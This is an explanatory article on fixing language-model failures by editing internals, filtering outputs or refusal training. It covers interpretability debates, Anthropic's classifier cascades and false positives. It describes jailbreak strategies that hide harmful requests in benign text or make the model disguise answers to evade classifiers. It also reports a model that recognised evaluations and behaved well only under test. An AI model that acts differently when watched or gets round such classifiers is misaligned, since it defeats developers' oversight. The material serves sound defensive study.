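# Fixing AI failures by editing the model's internals or by filtering its outputs: which fixes last, and what they break

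## What is the difference between fixing a model and filtering it, and why might it matter?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text using billions of numbers set during training rather than rules written by a programmer. When a model misbehaves, the developer therefore has no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model further until the behaviour goes away, find and change the numbers responsible, or leave the model alone and put a filter between it and the user. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, hope that changing the numbers responsible will produce fixes that last longer and cause fewer other problems.

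### One failure, corrected in different ways

Suppose that a company called Alder releases a chat model, and that the model, when users ask who made it, names Alder's rival Birch. (The example is invented. One can imagine that Alder's training text contained a great many conversations with Birch's chatbot.)

The quickest remedy is an output filter. Alder writes a separate program that checks every answer before the user sees it and replaces any claim that Birch built the assistant with a sentence giving the right name. Working filters are often classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, but they are used in the same way. The filter doesn't change the model, which still produces "Birch". Anyone who runs the model without the filter will see that name, and so will a user whose question draws it out in a form the program doesn't recognise, such as in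 Finnish. The filter can also put Alder's name into a correct answer about who made a Birch product. Engineers call this a false positive, because the filter has treated a harmless exchange as a harmful one.

For refusal training, Alder would gather a few thousand questions about the model's origins, pair each with a reply such as "I can't discuss who built me", and train the model on the pairs. Training adjusts numbers throughout the model, wherever a change makes the desired reply more likely, and nobody at Alder chooses which ones. Afterwards the model declines to answer, but the link to Birch may remain, because the training pushed the model towards declining and did not target the link. Refusal suits requests for dangerous help better than it suits a wrong name, since users who ask who built the model would like an answer.

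An internal edit starts with localisation, the search for the parts of the model that make it say "Birch" when the text is about the assistant's maker. If Alder's researchers find a handful of such parts, they alter only those, so that the model says "Alder" instead. If the edit works, the model gives the right name in Finnish too, without a filter. But the same parts may also help the model answer questions about Birch, in which case it may now tell people that Alder's founder started Birch.

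Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinctions. Many researchers use "unlearning" for any change after which a model no longer has, or no longer shows, some piece of knowledge. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for changes that leave the model nearly indistinguishable from one that the developer trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$, where $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the part the model should forget. By that standard, Alder would have to compare its repaired model with one trained without the Birch conversations, and none of the remedies above aims to match such a model. A filter controls what the deployed system shows, refusal training changes when the model abstains, and editing overwrites an association. Yoon and colleagues are most concerned about measurement, because any method that stops the model from answering will pass a test that only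 checks whether the old answer has stopped appearing.

### The parts of a model that a fix can reach

An internal edit can change a model's weights or its activations. Weights are set during training and stay the same whatever text the model then reads. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is reading, so they change with the text.

Most current language models are transformers, a design built as a stack of layers. At each word position the model keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers), the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

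$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

with a rescaling step left out. Because each step is an addition, the vector at the end is the starting vector plus everything that the layers contributed, and the model turns that final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. A researcher can therefore ask how much any one component raised the score of "Birch".

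The attention part of a layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others, then adds a mixture of their information, weighted by those strengths, to that position. In Alder's model, a head might carry the information that the question was "who made you" to the position where the answer begins.

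The MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. A neuron has one list of weights that it multiplies with the incoming vector to get a single number, its activation $s_j$, and a second list $v_j$ that it scales by that number and adds to the residual stream:

$$\text{mlp}(x) = \sum_j s_j(x)\, v_j$$

Many recent models have a third list that acts as a gate on the activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the vector it adds always lies along the same line, and the text determines how much of it the neuron adds. For example, a neuron in Alder's model might become active on questions about the assistant's maker, and its $v_j$ might raise the score of "Birch". The researchers could change the weights by rewriting $v_j$,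 or change the activations by holding $s_j$ at zero while the model runs.

A concept can also correspond to a direction in the residual stream that matches no single neuron. Researchers can look for such a direction by recording activations on texts that involve the concept and subtracting the activations on similar texts that do not, which gives a vector $v$. A probe, a small classifier that reads activations, can estimate how far the current text's activations point along $v$. Steering replaces the activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it.

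Zhang and colleagues distinguish finding a component from changing it, though the same operation can do both. For example, a researcher can set a head's output to zero once to see how the score of "Birch" changes, or set it to zero in every conversation to change how the model behaves. Among ways of changing a model, they distinguish weight updates, which are permanent, from changes to activations, which must be applied each time the model runs. A weight edit is saved in the model file. Steering, which changes activations, normally isn't, so anyone who runs the file without the steering code gets the original model, and in that respect steering is no better than a filter.

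### How to tell whether a fix lasts, and what it breaks

Durability is how well a fix keeps working when circumstances change. Five kinds of change matter here, and a fix can survive one but fail another.

New wording is the mildest test of whether a fix lasts. People will ask Alder's model which firm's engineers built it, or put the question in Finnish, or bury it in a longer request. Yoon and colleagues point to several studies in which paraphrases or questions in other languages often recovered content that a method had apparently removed.

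Deliberate pressure comes from people who want the old behaviour and keep changing their approach until they get it. This is harder for a fix to withstand than new wording, because these people adapt their questions to the fix. If the developer has published the weights, they can also tamper with the model's internals.

People often train a model further with no bad intent. For example, a customer might adapt Alder's model to insurance questions and unintentionally bring back the old answer about Birch. In work that Yoon and colleagues cite, small amounts of extra training revealed information the model had supposedly forgotten. Quantisation, the routine practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory, had the same effect.

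Later edits raise a similar worry. After correcting the maker's name, Alder corrects the release date and then several hundred other facts, and some of those edits may change weights that the first correction depends on.

The last test is whether each fix carries over to a new model version. An edit to particular weights doesn't, because the new model has different weights, so Alder's researchers would have to find the right place to edit again. They would also have to repeat refusal training, though they could reuse the examples. A filter works on text, so Alder could put the same one around the new model and would only need to check that it still works on the new model's phrasing.

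Because a filter sits outside the model, further training and later edits to the model do not change the filter's code, although they may change the answers it has to recognise. This gives filters an advantage on some of these tests. The main argument for internal edits is that they may hold up better against reworded prompts and deliberate attempts to cause the failure, since a filter has to recognise the failure in every form it takes.

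Durability alone is easy to achieve. A filter that blocked every answer containing a company name would stop Alder's model from crediting Birch in nearly any phrasing, but it would also make the model useless for business questions. So a fair test also has to count side effects, meaning changes to behaviour that the fix was not meant to alter. For a filter, these are mostly false positives. Refusal training can make a model decline harmless requests, and an internal edit can damage facts or skills that rely on the same components as the failure.

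When a correction changes a fact, it is not always obvious which other changes are side effects. If the model now names Alder as its maker, it should also place its maker's head office in Alder's city. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and an edit can go wrong by producing too few of them or the wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a system should avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France after the fact that Paris is the capital has been removed. Nothing inside the model settles the question, so the developer has to decide where the correction should stop before anyone can say that it went too far.

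### Why an internal edit might last longer

The failure in Alder's model can appear in an unlimited number of forms, and a filter has to recognise each one. If all the forms come from one place inside the model, changing that place would fix them all, including those nobody at Alder thought of. This intuition holds only if four things are true.

1. The failure has a compact cause. A small set of components, or a single direction, produces "Birch" whatever the phrasing. If thousands of components each contribute a little, or if quite different ones do the work in English and in Finnish, there is no small thing to edit.
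2. Researchers can find that cause. Their methods have to pick out the components that produce the answer, as opposed to components that merely happen to be active at the same time.
3. Researchers can change it alone. Either the components do nothing else that matters, or the edit can separate the faulty contribution from the useful ones.
4. The model has no other route to the same behaviour. Transformers can contain redundant components, and if some of these still lead to "Birch" once the edited ones no longer do, the failure returns.

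Given all four, an edit should hold under new wording, because every wording passes through the part that changed. For the same reason, it should hold against people who deliberately try to get around it, at least if they can only type questions. It should also have few side effects. There is less reason to expect the edit to survive further training, which could rebuild the link to Birch from scratch, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to carry over to a new version of the model.

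The damage depends on which premise fails. If the cause is compact and the researchers find it but cannot change it alone, Alder gets a lasting fix that breaks other things. If the model can produce the same failure by another route, the fix looks clean in testing and then fails in use, which is probably worse. The premises may also hold for some failures and not for others. For example, a wrong name seems more likely to have a compact cause than a general habit of flattery. Meeting all four requirements together is also harder than meeting any one. If each held for 80% of failures (a made-up figure), independently of the rest, all four would hold for only about 41% ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$).

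### Can interpretability support repair?

The most hopeful proponents of interpretability want it to make models debuggable, roughly as software is. Engineers would trace a failure to a mechanism, change the mechanism with predictable results, and then certify, for some limited set of inputs, that the failure is gone and other behaviour is unchanged. This doesn't require a guarantee that the model will never do harm on any input. Software engineers can likewise prove that a given routine in a web browser handles memory safely without proving that the browser will never crash. Engineers would also search systematically for other routes to the same failure, so they wouldn't simply rely on the most fragile premise, that no such routes exist.

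Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes the practical case for interpretability with an incident from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but only users' reports revealed the problem. In Goodfire's view, OpenAI's methods gave it little insight into what it was changing inside the model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells interpretability. The episode is evidence that outside testing can miss a failure, but not that examining the model's internals would have caught this one.

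In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would now choose concrete problems, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try the simplest methods first. One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, on which the team had spent much of 2024. Researchers train these separate models to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, hoping that each direction stands for one concept. The rewritten activations never quite matched the originals. The team had also predicted that classifiers using these directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, but they generally did not. Self-repair was another obstacle, because when researchers switch off one component, others can compensate and mislead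 them about what that component did.

The team illustrates its new approach with an internal intervention that worked. Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. The researchers then subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. So researchers can intervene usefully in a model they understand only in part. But this intervention was used to measure the model, and a lasting repair would have to meet a higher standard. Google DeepMind itself notes that it is hard to verify whether a change of this kind reflects the behaviour of interest or is a by-product of the intervention.

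The team asked people to treat ambitious work as one bet among several, not to stop it. But one commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries rarely come from people who demand a route to impact in advance, and asked whether Newton or Darwin could have given one. Another, a longtime sceptic, thanked the team for speaking openly and thought the outcome was entirely foreseeable.

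Some months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) had gone further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, arguing that a large model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by following molecules. They also argue that reducing the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to an explanation a person can grasp, perhaps a paragraph long, loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to be responsible for the model's behaviour, but these explained it less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

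Some of this is weak as an argument against repair. The compression argument is about understanding a whole model, and Alder needs to understand only one behaviour. The Chinchilla result is more troubling, because a durable fix has to survive changes of format. It is also troubling that, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note, models often keep much the same overall behaviour after entire layers are removed, which makes it hard to be confident that a model has only one route to any behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support changing models from the inside, but they object to starting with neurons and circuits. They favour representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report having used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Hendrycks's own group works on this method.

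Researchers had largely given up on interpreting individual neurons because many appeared to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. In a famous example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition: a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions, so which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread this evidence. He holds that a neuron usually starts with one job and takes on related ones, as when a neuron for "iy" came to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself". In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B,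 roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative) have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what one counts as a single thing.

Reactions to the essay were mixed. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, just as someone can know what nearly every word in a contract means and still not know what happens when somebody breaks it.

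Cammarata's company, Goodfire, followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, from which a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. That accuracy is impressive, but the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy contrast, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that how legible a model looks depends on the prompts one studies, and that the original reason for looking inside was to deal with behaviour nobody expected. How well a repair seems to work also depends on the prompts used to test it,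 and the prompts that defeat it are likely to be unusual.

Model size also matters. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per word to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The study didn't measure how many neurons are behind any one failure, but it suggests that a "sparse" set of neurons in a large model can still be very large.

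The best place to edit a model may depend on where superposition occurs, if it occurs at all. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but doubts that it extends to the neurons, because interference between concepts would create too much noise. If that is right, changing a neuron should have fewer side effects than changing a direction in the residual stream.

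An easily understood neuron can help engineers find the cause of a failure, but that cause may still involve many neurons, and those neurons may also affect other answers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) largely supports interpreting models through their neurons. In the cases it sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The paper also traced a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that adds the name "John" both when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel and when it concerns a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. Silencing that neuron to correct one of those answers would interfere with the other.

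## How does output filtering work, and what does it cost?

An output filter avoids the damage that silencing a shared neuron can do, but it misses some harmful answers and blocks some harmless ones. Much of the work of building a filter is balancing these two errors.

The best-documented filters come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It uses them mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more recently with cyberattacks. Most of the figures below are therefore Anthropic's measurements of its own product, although outsiders did much of the work of attacking the filters.

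### From a written policy to a blocked answer

A filter begins with a policy on what the model may produce. Alder's policy could be a single rule that no answer may claim Birch built the assistant. A policy on chemical weapons is harder to write, since nearly all chemistry is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a "constitution", a list of categories in ordinary language. The list prohibits some categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and expressly allows others, such as explaining high-school chemistry. The allowed categories were essential for keeping needless refusals down.

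The developer then turns the policy into training examples. Sharma and colleagues had a language model without safety training write questions for every category, then harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these, and rewrote some as jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also added ordinary exchanges collected from contractors so that the classifier would learn to recognize harmless use.

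The classifiers themselves are language models with extra training. One reads the user's question. Another reads the answer while the protected model is still writing it, and after each token (a word or piece of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ with label $y$, where $y = 1$ means harmful, training minimises

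$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises the classifier wherever in the answer its estimate is far from the label, so it learns to predict from the opening whether harmful content will follow. The first term preserves the classifier's ability to predict text, which makes training more stable.

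Developers next choose a threshold, the score at which the filter acts. Lowering it stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Developers often decide how many refusals they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the successor to the 2025 system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

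Finally, the system acts on the classifier's result. It can cut the answer off, replace it (as Alder's filter does with the wrong name), pass the question to a weaker model, or only record the exchange for a person to review. This step can fail even when the classifier is right. During the 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues found that a software error was letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which had made one participant seem to have beaten the filter completely.

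### How the 2025 classifiers held up

Sharma and colleagues were most worried about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Someone with no training who wants to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers to many questions, so a trick that works once is of limited use to them. The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten questions about weapons, and offered up to $15,000. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none got more than six answered with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

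That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The team therefore built new classifiers from a smaller model, using a constitution about chemical weapons, and tested them on automatically generated jailbreak attempts. The system refused more than 95% of the attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also increased the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

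The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by people. The low refusal rate was measured on the later classifiers, which were evaluated with an automated test. The 2025 results make it plausible that a filter can be both strong and tolerable, but they don't demonstrate both in a single system.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further attacks on the 2025 design exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier, which checked the answer without the question, missed it too.

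When attackers make a model disguise its answers, the answers become less accurate. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. This is somewhat reassuring, because attackers get worse advice, but Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between the two attacks as a sign that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

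Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges each stretch of the answer together with the question that prompted it. In new tests with eight weapons questions, they counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of them answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. These counts are so small that if the two designs were equally strong and every query had the same chance of success, the new one would still do this well about a quarter of the time by luck. A later version using the same approach had 5 in 569,000, almost the same rate as the first version, which makes the improvement more believable.

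The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front of it, about a third of the size, which reads everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can afford to be jumpy, since a flag at this stage only leads to a second look. About 10% of the traffic goes on to the larger classifier. If reading an exchange with the larger one costs 1 unit, the average cost is now roughly

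$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

units, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of it. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost of the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

Most of the remaining expense came from having a second model read text that the protected model had already processed. A probe avoids this by using activations that exist anyway. At token $t$, it takes the protected model's activations $\psi_t$ and computes

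$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from training and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. This costs next to nothing. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over a window of tokens, so that one odd word could not set the probe off. They also changed the training so that a probe could treat an innocent opening as innocent even if the answer later turned harmful.

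Unlike steering, a probe only measures the model's activations, so it doesn't change the answer. Using a probe therefore requires much less understanding of the model's internals than editing them does. A probe can rely on activity that accompanies harmful answers, even if that activity doesn't cause them and has other useful functions.

Probes and separate classifiers also tend to miss different attacks, so the final system uses both. A probe screens everything, and a probe and an external classifier together judge what it escalates. The researchers ran this system silently on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It used less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Multiplying the published ratios suggests that the system adds around 1% to the computation needed to run the model, though the comparison is rough because the models changed along the way.

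In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got all eight questions answered in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. But experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes. The classifiers have made attacks take more time and resources, but the current version may still have universal jailbreaks.

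### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a filter's flags can be false even if its false-positive rate is only 0.1%. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of the harmful ones. If the filter also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000, it raises about 1,095 flags in total, and about 91% of them are false.

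In general, if a share $b$ of exchanges is harmful, and the filter catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

In the example, 8.7% of flagged exchanges are actually harmful. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. When harm is rare, a developer who wants flags to be reliable should reduce false positives first.

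A filter can be worth having even if most of its flags are wrong. Interrupting a thousand conversations is a minor harm if any of those 95 exchanges might have helped somebody build a weapon. But the same filter would be unacceptable if every flag closed the user's account.

A filter's average error rate also doesn't show which users its mistakes affect. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and that their questions can look just like an attacker's. The filter's mistakes are concentrated among these users, while someone who uses the model to plan dinners may never encounter one.

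A filter's false-positive rate per exchange is easy to confuse with its rate per session, which can be much higher. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of exchanges would interrupt nearly 5% of sessions if each session had 50 exchanges and the errors occurred at random ($1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$). Long coding sessions have well over 50 exchanges, so the filter would interrupt a larger share of them.

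### Asking the model to check itself

In October 2026 Anthropic described a way to look for misuse that uses less computation. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then outputs whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the exchange, with a one-sentence explanation (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*). The check adds little computation because the processed conversation is still in memory.

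With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Harm that both classifiers miss doesn't lower the 78%, because that figure is measured only against the stronger classifier's labels. In the hypothetical service above, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 10,000 false flags. That would be far too many for blocking answers, and self-assessment happens after the answer anyway. The rate is more reasonable for deciding which conversations to examine next, especially when flags come with a priority score.

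O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same weights that produced the answer. A small separate classifier understands less, but a prompt that got the main model to cooperate may not have worked on it. O'Shei expects sensible companies to keep both kinds of check. The objection seems right, and an average over all flagged conversations is a weak guide to those in which someone has already manipulated the model. But Zhang, Xia and their co-authors report that since June self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so it adds something, even if nobody should rely on it alone.

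### The false positives of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the system notified the user. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions.

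Being switched to Opus 4.8 was a mild inconvenience for most people, since it is a capable model and an answer from it is more useful than a refusal. But biologists could barely use Fable 5 for their work, because the system passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

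Anthropic changed the classifiers several times over the summer, and some of the changes increased false positives. It had hidden another safeguard, aimed at the development of advanced language models, but soon told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible and that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. Visible flags help attackers by showing them which requests trigger the filter, so a developer may have to broaden the filter to compensate. Later, after suspending access to Fable 5, Anthropic restored it with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

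The biology classifier, by contrast, became narrower. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company started with a very broad filter because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. As a wide safety margin, the filter also blocked requests that were very likely harmless. In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were then passed to the weaker model.

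That is a large improvement for people who want to understand a lab result, but the 85% counts all biology requests that set off the filter, without separating mistakes from correct catches. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally" fire on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. The company decided to keep blocking dual-use requests, so virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. A virologist with an innocent question can get the weaker answer even when the classifier works exactly as its constitution specifies, and better training won't change that. A different policy for people whose identity and work the company has checked might help, and Anthropic has begun to offer access on those terms.

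### What a filter cannot fix

A filter can only block what it can detect. Alder's filter works because somebody at Alder already knows that Birch didn't build the model. If the model gives a customer the wrong year for a tax rule in a fluent, ordinary-looking paragraph, the filter would need the right year to catch the error. A system that had the right year for every such question could answer the questions itself. A checker with access to reference documents can catch some of these errors, but a classifier trained to detect dangerous topics will miss them because the topic isn't dangerous.

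Filters that judge one exchange at a time also have trouble detecting harm spread over many, because someone can divide a project into requests that each look unremarkable. A company has to keep records to look for such patterns, and with Fable 5 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic, including business customers'. Refusal rates don't measure this drawback of filtering. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic began a public beta in November of a system that looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

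A filter also doesn't remove anything from the model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies on the same day as Fable 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. This lets Anthropic serve the public and vetted specialists with one model, but other people may also gain access to the unfiltered model.

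A filter's protection depends on every route to the model passing through it, and a route can be left unfiltered by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors, many with weak screening. An attacker with a contractor's account wouldn't have needed a clever prompt to get around the classifiers. Because the classifiers weren't running, the case isn't evidence that they are inaccurate.

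A developer that publishes a model's weights can't make anyone run the filter. Oathout and colleagues tested a range of models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, and the leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%. We can't attribute the whole gap to filters, because the models' training also differs. Still, someone blocked by a filter can often ask the same question of a model without one.

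### What a filter makes easier

Despite these limits, a developer can repair a filter without changing the model. Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier over several weeks without risking Fable 5's skill at coding or French. If the new classifier had turned out worse, the company could have restored the old one. A developer can also run a filter on live traffic without blocking anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did, to measure its flag rate before it affects users.

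Another benefit of a filter is that developers can test it separately, letting testers attack it for months while the model behind it stays the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to find at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and in October it said it had met that goal. Automated attacks of that quality would let a developer test each new version of a filter in far less time than it takes to recruit hundreds of people, though attackers can build similar tools.

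A filter that reads only text can also move to a new model, as Alder's could, and the developer can use the filter's constitution to generate new training data at any time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presents one model under two names, with different safeguards for the public and for vetted users, so this arrangement has already carried over from one generation to the next.

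The newest filters depend a little more on the model they monitor. The filter in the cascade that uses the least compute is now a probe, which reads the activations of one particular model. A new model has different activations, so the developer has to train the probe again. Further training of the same model could also shift the activations enough to make an old probe unreliable, so the developer has to check the probe whenever the model's internals change. Retraining takes little compute and can reuse the labelled examples, so this is a minor nuisance for a company that controls its own models.

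## What does refusal training change, and how deep does it go?

Refusal training puts the safeguard into the weights, so anyone who copies the model file gets the safeguard too, which isn't true of a filter. But further training changes those same weights. How much refusal survives depends on what the original refusal training altered. In the chat models that researchers have examined most closely, it mainly altered the opening words of an answer.

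### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually start with example refusals, like the pairs of questions and replies that Alder would gather. For a request $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token, given the request and the reply so far. Every token of the reply has its own term in the sum, which will matter below.

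Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the chat model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. When the request is dangerous, the preferred answer is a refusal.

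With either method, the developer may have a written policy, but the model learns only from judgements based on it and has to infer the rules. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the policy itself to o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI put the relevant policy text in the prompt and had a model reason about it and answer. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting examples, which taught it to recall the rules unaided. Next, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could read the policy. In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

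Training a model to reason about a safety policy doesn't necessarily replace its old behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still answered some requests unsafely. When they tried those requests eight more times, more than half of the new answers were safe in many cases. The unsafe answers had activations closer to those of the original model, before this training. Choosing the answer least similar to the original model out of eight cut the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but lowered scores on two tests of general ability by 7.6% and 11.4%.

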